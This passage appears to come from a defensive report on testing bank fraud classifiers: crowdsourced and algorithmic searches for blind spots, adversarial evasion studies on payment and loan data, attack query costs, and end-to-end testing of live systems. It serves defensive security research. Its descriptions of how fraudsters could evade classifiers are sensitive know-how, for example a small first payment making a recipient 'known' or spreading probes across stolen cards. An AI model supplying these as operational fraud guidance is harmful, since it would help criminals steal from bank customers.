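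By a rough comparison, the game finds errors more cheaply than random inspection. At 27 errors per 100 submissions, players' basic fees and rewards come to at most 51 cents per error, excluding small bonuses and the judges' time. According to *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011), workers on that platform label 2,500 websites an hour for $12. At that rate, the 20,000 random inspections needed to find one missed page would cost $96.

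### Whether the errors form regions

Unrelated errors would be of little use to anyone trying to understand a classifier. To test whether the players' finds had anything in common, Attenberg and colleagues used only those finds to train a new model to separate the offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The model did well on finds it had not been trained on, whereas it would have done badly if the errors were unrelated. It also did better than a model trained in the same way on the students' pages. Each model did poorly on the other group's pages, which suggests that the two methods found different kinds of error.

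The players' behaviour may explain part of this result. Ipeirotis notes that once people found a hole, they kept probing it, for example with pornography in several languages. A hundred pages that exploit the same trick will look coherent whichever model is used. They show that the trick keeps working, so the region is real, but they are little evidence of how many other regions exist. Ipeirotis responded by setting three levels of reward. The highest was for confident errors that the researchers could not have predicted from earlier finds, the middle one for confident errors that they could have predicted, and the lowest for cases about which the classifier was already unsure.

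### Letting an algorithm choose what people check

Players had to find every error themselves, whereas in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), an algorithm picks the cases and people only label them. Their example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which every dog was black and every cat was white or brown. It learned to tell them apart by colour and confidently called a white dog a cat. The researchers assume that such errors cluster, and cite the longer 2015 journal version of Beat the Machine in support. They also assume that the available features can distinguish the clusters, because otherwise no algorithm could do better than blind search.

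The method takes all the cases that the classifier confidently put in the class where errors are expensive. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar scores, each with a short description such as "new recipient and amount under €500". It then treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler divides his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others he has hardly tried. Leaving out an adjustment for groups that are running out of cases, the next check goes to the group with the highest value of

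ū + √(2 · ln t / n),

where ū is the average reward from the group so far, n is the number of checks in it and t is the number of checks in all groups. The second term is large for groups that people have rarely checked.

In an invented example, a bank has checked 60 approved payments, and each fraud found counts as a reward of 1.

| Group | Checked | Frauds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known recipient, usual device | 30 | 0 | 0 + 0.52 = 0.52 |
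| New recipient | 20 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.64 = 0.74 |
| Known recipient, new device | 10 | 0 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 |

The bank next checks a payment from a new device, the group it knows least about. If five of these payments turn out to be genuine, payments to new recipients become the top priority for checking again.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, product reviews and pictures of cats and dogs. In most tests, they created the blind spots by removing groups of examples from the training data. The method's groups concentrated the errors better than random groups of the same sizes did. On the pictures, the full method came closer to the reward from always choosing the best group than checking at random or checking the least certain cases did.

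The conditions were much easier than a bank's. People checked 20% of all the confident cases. In the earlier example of a million payments, that would mean nearly 200,000 checks, which would take a team that checks 100 a day more than five years. The threshold for confidence was only 65%, so a fraud with a score of 0.30 would have counted as a confident error, although a bank could catch it by lowering its own threshold for flagging fraud.

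The formula also works less well when fraud is rare. If 1% of the payments in the worst group are fraudulent, ū is about 0.01, and the second term does not fall that low until the bank has checked roughly 250,000 of the group's payments. Until then, the algorithm spreads its checks almost evenly across groups. The bank could shrink the second term, but it would still need about 300 checks in the worst group for a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud.

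A bandit that does find something tends to stay there. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best strategy under Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward returned near-copies, mostly tabby cats photographed close to a cage. They replaced the reward with one for coverage,

Σₓ c(x) · max similarity(x, q),

where the sum runs over all the confident cases x, c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and q ranges over the errors found so far. A second error next to the first adds almost nothing, while one in a new region adds a lot. Their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit across four datasets. It would be surprising if it hadn't, since the bandit was pursuing a different goal, but coverage is probably closer to what a bank wants. Ten different ways past the classifier are worth more than ten examples of one.

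### Searching labelled records for weak subgroups

If a bank already has labels, it can look for groups with many errors without having anyone check more cases. Software goes through combinations of feature values, calculates the error rate in each group and lists the groups with rates far above average. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of frauds overall, but 14 of the 20 frauds sent to new recipients late at night in amounts under €500. If the true miss rate for that group were also 20%, 14 or more misses would occur by chance about twice in a million times.

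Results from small groups are less reliable. Ten features with five bands each form 15,000 groups when combined three at a time. If every group contained five frauds, about a hundred groups would show four or more misses by chance. The standard of evidence therefore has to rise as the software examines more groups, and a blind spot with only a handful of known frauds may not meet it.

This check takes little effort, so a bank has little reason to skip it. But it can only find missed fraud that somebody later reported, and unreported fraud makes its group look safer than it is.

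### Asking people for exceptions to a rule

People may find it easier to contradict a specific claim than to search for errors without a starting point. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) first learned short rules that approximate a classifier's confident decisions. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". They then showed a worker a review that fitted the rule. If the review was actually negative, the worker had found an error. Otherwise, the worker tried to rewrite it as a negative review that still fitted the rule, for instance by complaining that the best part was the end credits.

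On three sets of texts, this method earned 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit, counting each confident error as a gain and subtracting the cost of the work. Showing the rules helped a great deal on two of the sets but not on the film reviews, where the rules were right about the classifier only 61% of the time. Choosing the rules with a bandit rather than at random made no large difference, so the benefit seems to come from giving people a clear statement to challenge.

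The comparison favours the workers in one respect, because they could invent texts while the bandit could only pick from existing ones. An invented text may be something nobody would write. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a public contest in which Google's researchers avoided this problem by requiring entrants to find real, unaltered photographs in an existing collection. Entrants scored when human judges disagreed with the average verdict of several models.

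Rules of this kind would suit a fraud team. In the three-tree example, an analyst could see the gap from the rule "up to €500, therefore legitimate" without reading the trees. But the rules only approximate the classifier, so the bank would have to run any example she found through the classifier itself.

### Language models that propose cases

Language models can now do some of this work. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave the same tasks to 168 paid participants and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model. Each started from a text that a smaller classifier had confidently misclassified, usually after a program had changed a few words or letters. The person or model suggested a possible cause of the error and another possible weakness in the classifier, then wrote new texts to exploit each.

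The researchers judged these texts by retraining the classifier on them and counting the confident errors that remained. The language model's texts reduced confident errors by 23% on average and the participants' texts by 22%. Adding the known errors with correct labels reduced them by 7% to 9%. The language model cost $46 and the participants $1,072.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, people's texts cut confident errors by 35% in one classifier and 52% in another, while the language model's texts cut them by 8% and 47%. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, people's texts increased confident errors in one test, and several participants had not understood the task. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference,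 which the language model missed.

This suggests that a bank should use both people and language models. A language model can write a hundred scam stories in minutes, and newer models would probably write better ones than GPT-3.5 did. But a story is useful only if it could happen in the bank's own system, and checking that takes someone who knows how payments work. The experiment also mostly tested small changes in wording, so it is weak evidence that a language model would produce stories about new kinds of fraud.

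### Whether card fraud reveals itself

Attenberg and colleagues list fraud detection models among those that can fail without warning, but they exclude card fraud from the problem their game is meant to solve. They argue that a cardholder will eventually report a payment she didn't make, whereas nobody tells an advertising firm that it has missed a page of hate speech.

That is largely true of stolen cards, though the reports are slow and incomplete. It is less true when a fraudster persuades the customer to pay, because she may believe for months that she has made an investment and may be too embarrassed to complain when she finds out. This exception is large because such manipulation is now the main form of credit transfer fraud by value.

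Some frauds have no victim who could complain. If a fraudster takes out a loan under an invented name, the bank sees a borrower who stopped paying and may record the loan as an ordinary bad debt. In money laundering, both parties to the transfer want it to go through.

The opposite error, declining a genuine payment, can go unnoticed because the bank may count the payment as prevented fraud. The game's second task, finding harmless pages that the classifier flagged, corresponds to this error.

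The case for paying people is therefore strongest for false applications, money laundering and scams that persuade customers to send money. It is weaker for stolen cards, because customers' reports will eventually reveal most gaps, though a paid tester might still find a gap before any customer loses money.

Ipeirotis later took the idea into finance. In an undated interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he describes building a system to detect misconduct inside financial institutions. Teams of independent financial analysts invent cases that nobody has caught yet, to add to the past cases in the data. He gives no results that would show how well the approach works.

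### What fraud analysts can contribute

Few people could tell whether a row of aggregated features, such as a seven-day sum of €1,150 and a thirty-day mean of €43, describes a fraud, whereas most can tell whether a web page contains hate speech. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) raise a similar objection for images in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, arguing that it is unrealistic to ask people to create failing examples of anything but text. They instead had people describe existing pictures in words, and looked for pictures whose nearest neighbours by description differed from their nearest neighbours according to the classifier.

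An analyst can avoid the problem another way, by describing a fraud as a list of ordinary payments, with dates, amounts and recipients, and having the bank's own software compute the aggregated features. This also guarantees that the sums and averages are consistent with each other.

Suppose an analyst describes a caller who poses as the bank and asks a customer to send €20 to a "safe account" as a test, then €5,000 at 23:00. In the three-tree example, €5,000 to a new recipient at that hour would score 0.79, and an analyst would review it. After the €20 payment, however, the software treats the recipient as known, and the sum becomes

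F = −6.2 + 0.5 − 0.8 + 2.0 = −4.5, so s = 0.011.

An algorithmic search could show that the fraud score would fall if the recipient were known. It takes someone familiar with scams to see that a small first payment makes any recipient known. The bank could then add a feature that measures the time since the customer first paid each recipient.

Analysts spend their days on payments that the classifier flagged, so the frauds they think of first may be the ones it already catches. Staff who handle customers' complaints hear about the frauds it misses, so a bank should probably include them in the search.

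The reward would also need to change. Someone reading a page of hate speech can tell that the classifier was wrong, but a payment record does not show whether a thief made the payment. An analyst could copy a genuine €30 supermarket payment, claim a thief made it, and collect the full reward for its very low score, even though that score is right for nearly all such payments. The bank should instead pay for patterns in which fraud would be much more common than the score implies, and pay more if the analyst can name information that would distinguish the frauds from genuine payments.

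Attenberg and colleagues ran the game with anonymous players, but a bank could hardly do the same. The game depended on immediate verdicts, which would let a fraudster test his plans without consequences. Restricting the game to staff and vetted contractors reduces this risk but yields fewer and more similar ideas.

Paying people to find errors also doesn't show how often a fraud occurs, since people submit whatever they can think of. Ipeirotis planned to measure this by searching the web for pages similar to each error found. A bank can do this more easily by searching its own records. In the earlier example, 200 of a million payments are frauds that evade the classifier. If 20 of those frauds and 1,980 genuine payments fit a pattern that an analyst has described, reviewing about 300 of those 2,000 payments would give the bank at least a 95% chance of finding one of the frauds. A team that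 checks 100 payments a day would need three days, compared with 150 days if it sampled from all payments at random.

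## Whether laboratory attacks show what real fraudsters could do

A payment that evades the classifier in a test matters to a bank only if a fraudster could make the same payment and would find it worth the effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on attacks has mostly neglected this question. In the paper's view, real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, so their operators have given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. Defenders of worst-case testing reply that a bank should not assume that criminals will stay ignorant.

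### Evidence that real attackers use simple tactics

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no cases in which someone had altered an input to deceive a model the way researchers do. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest closely and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

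In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the human effort behind an attack, yet most research uses it as the main measure of what an attack requires. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and 78 considered only deep learning, which most fraud teams don't use.

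Attackers also face a whole system rather than a single model. Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers, and the early ones stop most mass attempts before they reach the deep learning models at the end. The filter does not respond immediately, and some attackers may not know that a model has classified them. Similarly, a card thief sees that a payment failed, but not whether the classifier, a hand-written rule or the card's spending limit stopped it.

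This is good evidence that simple methods often work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The phishing pages were all ones the model had marked as doubtful, so the sample would have missed any attack that pushed a page's score well past the threshold. A bank also couldn't tell from a payment whether a program had optimised it or someone had made a lucky guess. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

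Later work in other areas of security has not supplied the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had presented as real, and one of its reasons for discounting such cases is that academics carried them out without malice.

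### The case for testing the worst case anyway

An attacker can search for a weakness without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. This argument is especially strong for fraud classifiers, because gradients are useless against tree ensembles and any attack on one needs another method. The absence of gradients from real incidents is therefore only weak evidence that a bank's classifier has no weaknesses a patient thief could find.

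Another argument for assuming the worst case is the security principle that a system should stay safe even if its design leaks. Lunghi and colleagues discuss this principle but do not adopt it. A skilled attacker might obtain any single secret, for example by deceiving an employee, but they doubt that he could do so often enough to threaten the payment system as a whole. They assume that he may know how the bank computes its features, but not the current model's parameters or each card's history.

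That assumption suits a bank that wants to estimate next year's losses. But to learn how much a dishonest employee could help an accomplice steal, the bank needs to test the worst case, however unlikely. Much of the disagreement comes from using a test designed for one of these questions to answer the other.

### What a fraudster can change

Both sides accept that an attack must produce a feasible record. Write r for the raw payment, h for the customer's history, and A for the bank's software that computes features. The classifier scores

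x = A(r, h),

and the fraudster controls only some parts of r. The records within his reach are those that A returns for some payment he could actually make.

In the example at the start, the customer had already sent €670 that week before the €480 payment. A search that edits each feature separately might find that the classifier would pass a record with an amount of €480 and a weekly sum of €500. No payment can produce that record until the earlier payments drop out of the seven-day window, because even one cent more would bring the sum above €670.

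Carminati and colleagues show how much a test can overstate the threat if it doesn't check whether real payments could produce the altered records. When they assumed an insider could write aggregated records directly into the bank's system, a gradient method succeeded in 99.3% of attempts. An outsider would have to find a raw payment that the bank's software turns into the altered record, and often no such payment exists.

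It also matters which aggregated features the attacker can't control. Lunghi and colleagues' learned attacker got 75% of its simulated card payments past the random forest when it controlled every feature, but only 28% when the aggregated ones were hidden from it. Hiding only the features based on the customer's history lowered the share to just 74%, while hiding only those based on the payment terminal's history lowered it to 53%. In this simulation, the forest resisted well only when the attacker could control neither group.

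A fraudster could learn a customer's history by infecting her phone or computer with malware, or by tricking her into revealing her login details. Lunghi and colleagues consider this much harder to do on a large scale than stealing cards. They also cite earlier research suggesting that most card fraudsters pay no attention to the cardholder's usual spending before first using a stolen card. This research, which is some of the little evidence about real fraudsters in this literature, supports Apruzzese and colleagues.

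### Attacks on two real bank datasets

Carminati and colleagues built their attacks from raw payments, so every record they tested could exist. They used two sets of online transfers from the same banking group, 548,833 from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15. Both sets contained only legitimate payments, and the researchers worked with bank experts to add artificial frauds modelled on common schemes. These frauds made up about 1% of the total.

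They trained six detectors on payments from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them in February. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments it scored as most suspicious, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect. Each attacker had one of the four levels of knowledge described earlier and made only payments that their own surrogate model had passed. In the first scenario, the attackers aimed to make 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts. The table shows the results for attackers who knew nothing about the detector.

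| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion rate under attack | Attacks with at least one payment caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 93% |
| Boosted trees | 6% | 80% | 69% |
| Anomaly detector with random forest | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| The bank's own system | 88% | 95% | 6% |

The random forest passed 63% of the fraudulent payments and still caught part of 93% of the attacks. Both figures can be true because the evasion rate counts payments, while the last column counts victims. The surrogate passed 58.5% of the planned payments, so the attacker made about 12 per victim. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, the chance that all 12 passed would be

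0.63¹² ≈ 0.004.

The forest would then catch at least one payment in 99.6% of attacks. The actual figure is lower, perhaps because payments from the same account tend to pass or fail together, or because the attacker made far fewer than 12 payments from some accounts. In another scenario, with at most five payments per victim, the evasion rate was almost the same, at 62%, but the forest caught at least one payment in only 68% of attacks.

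The figure per victim is often more useful to a bank, since a single alert can lead an analyst to phone the customer and freeze the account. The losses were also much smaller than the evasion rate would suggest. In the first scenario, the random forest let through €650,507 of about €2.34 million in payments, or 28%. This may be because the evasion rate is an average over victims, or because the researchers stopped counting losses once the bank had caught an attack.

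The paper's abstract reports evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the detailed results include rates of 45%, 52%, 54%, 57% and 59%. All the rates below 60% were for the random forest, either alone or combined with an anomaly detector. The lowest was for the combination, against an attacker who held the bank's own training data. The abstract therefore makes the two strongest detectors look slightly weaker than they were.

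The bank's own system missed 88% of the artificial frauds even before the attack, mainly because the settings chosen by bank staff flagged little except foreign payments as suspicious. Little of its 95% evasion rate was therefore due to the attack. The attack had a much larger effect on the random forest, raising its miss rate from 4% to 63%.

Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals would use their method. The attacker needs a dataset of bank payments, which banks guard closely, and access to the victim's account. Against the random forest, he would have at best a 32% chance of finishing an attack on one victim without being caught, and getting caught could lead to arrest. The researchers also note that both datasets came from one bank and that banks can retrain their models more often than the experiment allowed. A real bank might therefore stop more fraud than the experiment suggests,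 although real fraudsters might also evade detection more often than the artificial ones, since they can use schemes the experts did not think of.

### Enforcing the rules of a loan

Most public datasets contain only finished features, so a tester cannot start from raw payments as Carminati and colleagues did. He has to write down the rules that a feasible record obeys and decide when to apply them. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much that decision matters. They ran the same attack, on the same neural network, in four ways:

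| Version | What happens to records that break a rule | Fields the attack may change |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing | All |
| Filtered | The tester discards them after the attack | All |
| Repaired | The program repairs them after every step | All |
| Repaired and limited | The program repairs them after every step | Only those a real attacker could influence |

The attack was constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD), which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy published in 2024. It adapts the projected gradient method to tables whose columns must obey rules. Zeng and colleagues ran it for ten steps and limited the change in each feature to 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. They did not enforce the column rules in the unconstrained and filtered versions.

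The researchers counted an attack as a feasible success when the altered record changed the model's prediction and obeyed every rule they had written. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Version | Loans | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained or filtered | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repaired and limited | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

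The loans come from Lending Club, an American lender, and the model predicts default rather than fraud. The main rule connects four fields:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where L is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose that the attack lowers the amount to $9,500 and, separately, the instalment to $300. The correct instalment for the smaller loan is $315.54, so a filter would throw the record away. The repaired version replaces $300 with $315.54 and carries on searching from there.

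An attack that moves the four fields independently will almost never satisfy the equation by accident, which is why only 3.7 successes survived the filter even though the attack had changed thousands of predictions. Because the unconstrained attack so seldom produced a valid loan application, the low number is not evidence that valid applications which fool the model are rare.

Limiting the attacker to fewer fields then raised the number of feasible successes. The success rates that Zeng and colleagues report imply that the repaired attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the limit. Without it, about a quarter of the altered records still broke some other rule, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. The limited attack left such fields alone because borrowers can't edit their credit records, and this probably kept it from breaking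 those rules. The attack evidently worked without changing these fields because the model relied heavily on others that a borrower can influence, such as the amount requested.

The online payments gave the opposite result. The main obstacle there was that the data store a card's brand in several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be 1. The attack changed these columns by fractions, producing cards that were, say, 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard, so none of its records were valid. Repairing the columns after each step gave 93.7 feasible successes. But most of the features the model relied on were internal ones that a customer cannot edit, and when Zeng and colleagues froze those, the number fell to 4.3.

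The model's PR-AUC scores show how misleading the simpler tests can be. On the online payments, PR-AUC fell from 0.433 before the attack to 0.075 after the unconstrained one, although none of the altered records was valid. It was 0.433 again after filtering, and 0.412 with repairs and limits. A bank that used the unconstrained test would have greatly overestimated how vulnerable this model was. On the loans, PR-AUC was 0.308 before the attack, 0.306 after filtering, and 0.105 with repairs and limits, so a bank that used the filter would have trusted a model that a borrower could fool.

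### How far to trust the benchmark

The loan model was weak even before the attack. Its PR-AUC was 0.308, not much above the 0.20 that random ranking would give, since about 20% of the loans had defaulted. The attack lowered the PR-AUC to about 0.107, the lowest possible value, which results from ranking every default as safer than every good loan. This may have been easy because the model could barely tell defaults from good loans.

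The 2,832.3 successful attacks amount to roughly 11% of the loans tested. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about 26,800 loans. Because any changed prediction counts as a success, the total may also include good loans that the attack made look risky, which no fraudster would want.

On the payment data, the test may understate how vulnerable the model is. With a budget of 0.1, the column for a card's true brand can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and another brand's column can rise only from 0 to 0.1. The repair then always restores the original brand, so the attack can never switch a category, however cheap the switch would be in practice. In the study by Kireev and colleagues, changing the device type or email domain, which are both categories, costs an assumed 10 to 20 cents.

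Freezing internal features can also make a classifier look safer than it is. Aggregated features change with the payment amount, and a test that freezes them misses this effect. Letting them vary freely instead allows impossible combinations. Recomputing them from the raw payment avoids both problems, but it requires data that usually only the bank has.

Zeng and colleagues also report that boosted trees tested on card payments had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Square Attack had a limit of 0.1 on the size of its changes. They report no limit for HopSkipJump, which usually has none because it starts from any record that passes and then makes the change as small as it can. The two scores therefore don't show how much more effective one attack is than the other, and they don't settle how robust the trees are to small changes.

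The results on other data fit this explanation. On the online payments, Square Attack lowered the trees' PR-AUC to 0.037 and HopSkipJump lowered it to 0.060. On the loans, the figures were 0.179 and 0.185. An unlimited budget would add little where small changes already cause most of the drop. This comparison is tentative because HopSkipJump ran only twice on the online payments and once on the loans. The card data are the scrambled European set that Fok and colleagues used, and a fiftieth of it contains only about ten frauds. A PR-AUC calculated from ten frauds can change a lot if the model ranks one of them differently, and the three runs varied widely.

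Three runs are few for such rare events, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. They also split the records at random rather than by date, so the experiment doesn't test how well an attack would work against a model facing newer payments. Because CAPGD needs gradients, they did not report the repaired versions for boosted trees alone, which banks are more likely to use. They did run Square Attack on the trees, but only unconstrained and with filtering.

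Attacks that enforce rules predate FraudBench. Zeng and colleagues describe several earlier methods, including one that repairs each gradient step and another that uses evolutionary search to generate valid records. TabularBench, which Simonetto and colleagues released in 2024, provides written rules, attacks that follow them and a public ranking of deep learning models for tabular data. It covers many more neural networks than FraudBench, but it isn't designed around rare fraud, tree ensembles or the fields that a fraudster controls. A bank could use its tools but couldn't rely on its ranking to choose a fraud classifier.

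### What fraudsters are known to probe

Fraudsters do probe payment systems on a large scale, but the best-documented probing looks for valid card details rather than weaknesses in a fraud classifier. In these attacks, called enumeration, criminals use software to submit many online purchases with guessed card details, and learn from the responses which numbers, expiry dates and security codes are real. According to the spring edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025), enumeration remains among the main threats to card payments. The fall edition (2025) examined card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration at least 12 months earlier.

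This evidence weakens the claim that criminals lack the patience or software for systematic testing. They automate attempts, learn from the responses and may wait a year before using what they learned. Visa says they also collect card details slowly to avoid detection. But these attacks only test whether a card exists. Finding the boundary between payments that a fraud classifier passes and those it stops is harder, because that boundary depends on the customer's history and moves when the bank retrains the classifier.

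More recent figures suggest that network-level defences have some effect. The number of unique enumeration attacks that Visa blocked rose by 13% over six months, according to its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* (2026), which draws on Visa's report, says that losses from enumeration were 16% lower in July to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The fall in losses is the stronger evidence, because a rise in blocked attacks could mean either better detection or more attempts. Both figures come from Visa, which has an interest in showing that its network is safe.

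According to Visa, criminals often turn to deceiving people as technical defences improve, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues. A fraudster who can persuade a customer to send money has little reason to spend weeks working out how the bank's classifier treats a stolen card.

Claims that AI has changed this balance are not well supported. Michael Jabbara, a senior vice president at Visa, said in a Visa statement (2026) that fraud that once required deep technical skill now takes only a prompt. He told American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) that criminals can automate and scale their attacks with much less expertise. That is plausible, and easier programming would reduce the human effort that Apruzzese and colleagues regard as a large part of an attack's cost. But neither statement includes a case of criminals using AI to probe a fraud classifier, and Visa sells fraud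 protection.

### How many attempts a live system would allow

A tester's queries cost almost nothing, whereas each of a card thief's queries is a real payment. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a measure of cost that reflects this difference:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the system flags, c₀ the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. For a card thief, c_flagged includes the loss of the card.

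The table compares typical numbers of attempts. The image figures are the median number of attempts needed to find one small change that fools a classifier. The payment figures cover the first 300 frauds by Lunghi and colleagues' learned attacker on simulated data, when the attacker could neither see nor change the aggregated features.

| Attack | Target | Attempts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Images | 3,591 | 1,789 |
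| RayS, a faster method | Images | 328 | 244 |
| Learned attacker | Random forest, card payments | 300 | 228 |
| Learned attacker | Neural network, card payments | 300 | 60 |

If the bank blocked a card after one flagged payment, an attack that performed as HopSkipJump did on images would use up nearly 1,800 cards to alter a single fraudulent payment, which would rarely be profitable. Results from such attacks are therefore useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but they poorly predict what an outsider would do.

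Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues modified existing attacks to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but their stealthiest version of HopSkipJump needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. This trade suits someone uploading pictures, because an unflagged query costs almost nothing. For a card thief, each unflagged query is a real payment that uses up part of the card's limit. The payment also enters the customer's history and changes the aggregated features of the next one, so the classifier receives a different record even if the thief repeats the same payment.

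*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the few hundred flagged queries of these stealthier attacks are more than enough to alert defenders. This is convincing when all the queries come from one account. But a criminal group attacking a payment system can spread its attempts over many stolen cards, and the bank sees a pattern only if it connects failures on different cards, for example through a shared shop or device. Enumeration makes this spreading easier because it produces large stocks of card details.

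Limits on attempts also protect some classifiers much better than others. The learned attacker failed on 228 of its first 300 payments against the random forest, and was still failing on about three in four after 1,000. Against the neural network, it failed on 60 of the first 300 and only about ten of the next 700. A group with a few dozen spare cards could withstand that smaller number of failures if it learned the result of each payment as quickly and reliably as the simulation assumed. The simulation also treated each attempt as a new payment and did not let the bank respond to repeated failures, so these figures are an upper estimate of the danger.

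Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because most attackers have limited knowledge. A bank can apply this to its own tests by setting a limit on flagged payments rather than on a mathematical distance. It could let a search control only raw payments, hide the customer's history from it, and stop it after 50 flagged payments. A weakness found under those conditions deserves attention before one that requires full access to the model and thousands of queries, because a thief could find it in the same way.

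## Whether testing a copy of the model tells you about the live system

Banks would normally run such tests on an offline copy of the classifier, because running invented frauds on the live system could move real money or lock genuine customers out of their accounts. The copy can contain the same trees as the live model and return the same scores, but a fraudster has to get past the whole system. Another control may stop a payment that the copy misses, and the live system may still let through one that the copy flags.

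### What surrounds the classifier

In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the terminal's checks and hand-written rules come before the classifier, and investigators come after it. Online payments add strong customer authentication, which a thief who has only a card number will usually fail. Banks also limit how much a customer can spend in a day and how many failed attempts a card can make. An offline copy has no such limits, so an attack that needs 300 tries may work on the copy but be blocked after the third on the live system.

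Extra controls help less if they share the classifier's weaknesses. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of frauds and the hand-written rules miss 50%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.2 · 0.5 = 10% of frauds get past both. But staff often write rules in response to the same past cases the classifier learned from. In the worst case, the rules miss every fraud the classifier misses, and 20% get through. The bank can't tell how many frauds get past both by testing each control separately.

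A low score can also let a payment skip another control. The EU's technical standards on strong customer authentication let a payment firm skip it for some remote payments that the firm identifies as low-risk through risk analysis. The limit is €100, €250 or €500, depending on how low the firm's fraud rate is. If the firm uses its classifier for that analysis, a payment in a blind spot may avoid authentication as well as detection.

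Some gaps exist only in the live system. An offline test would count a payment with a score of 0.71 as caught, but if analysts can check only 100 payments a day and 150 others scored higher that day, nobody looks at it. Delays in the data can also create gaps. In the two-feature classifier from the discussion of algorithmic search, a €600 payment that follows four others scores 0.86. If the live software still counts zero earlier payments because of a delay, the same payment scores 0.20 and passes. A test on complete historical records would not reveal this.

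### A test from start to finish

The test should start with a written description of the attacker, which keeps testers from adjusting their assumptions after they see the results. For example, a bank that wants to know what someone could do after taking over a customer's online account might assume that the attacker can choose the amount, time and recipient of each payment, can see past payments but not change them, and gives up after five blocked attempts.

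The team then collects confirmed frauds, say 200 from the past six months. These should include frauds customers reported, because the ones the classifier flagged show only how someone might disguise fraud the bank already recognises. A search program alters each raw payment, and the bank's software recomputes the aggregated features so that every case is a feasible record. The software has to use only the information available when the payment was made. Otherwise, a feature such as the number of complaints about the recipient could include the complaint about the fraud itself.

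Before running these cases, the team should rescore a few thousand recent payments on the copy and compare the results with the scores the live system recorded. A difference would suggest the copy is an older version or computes some feature differently. The team also needs to use the bank's actual threshold instead of the attack software's default.

Suppose that 60 of the 200 frauds have at least one altered version that passes the copy. The team replays these through a test environment that contains the rules, the limits and the alert queue but no real accounts. Authentication is harder to simulate because it depends on what the customer does. The team can calculate the results twice, once for a thief who can't confirm the payment and once for a fraudster who persuades the customer to confirm it. The numbers in this invented example are as follows.

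| Frauds with a version that passes, of 200 | Thief acts alone | Customer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the classifier | 60 | 60 |
| Hand-written rules as well | 45 | 45 |
| Authentication as well | 20 | 45 |
| Limits and alert queue as well | 15 | 37 |

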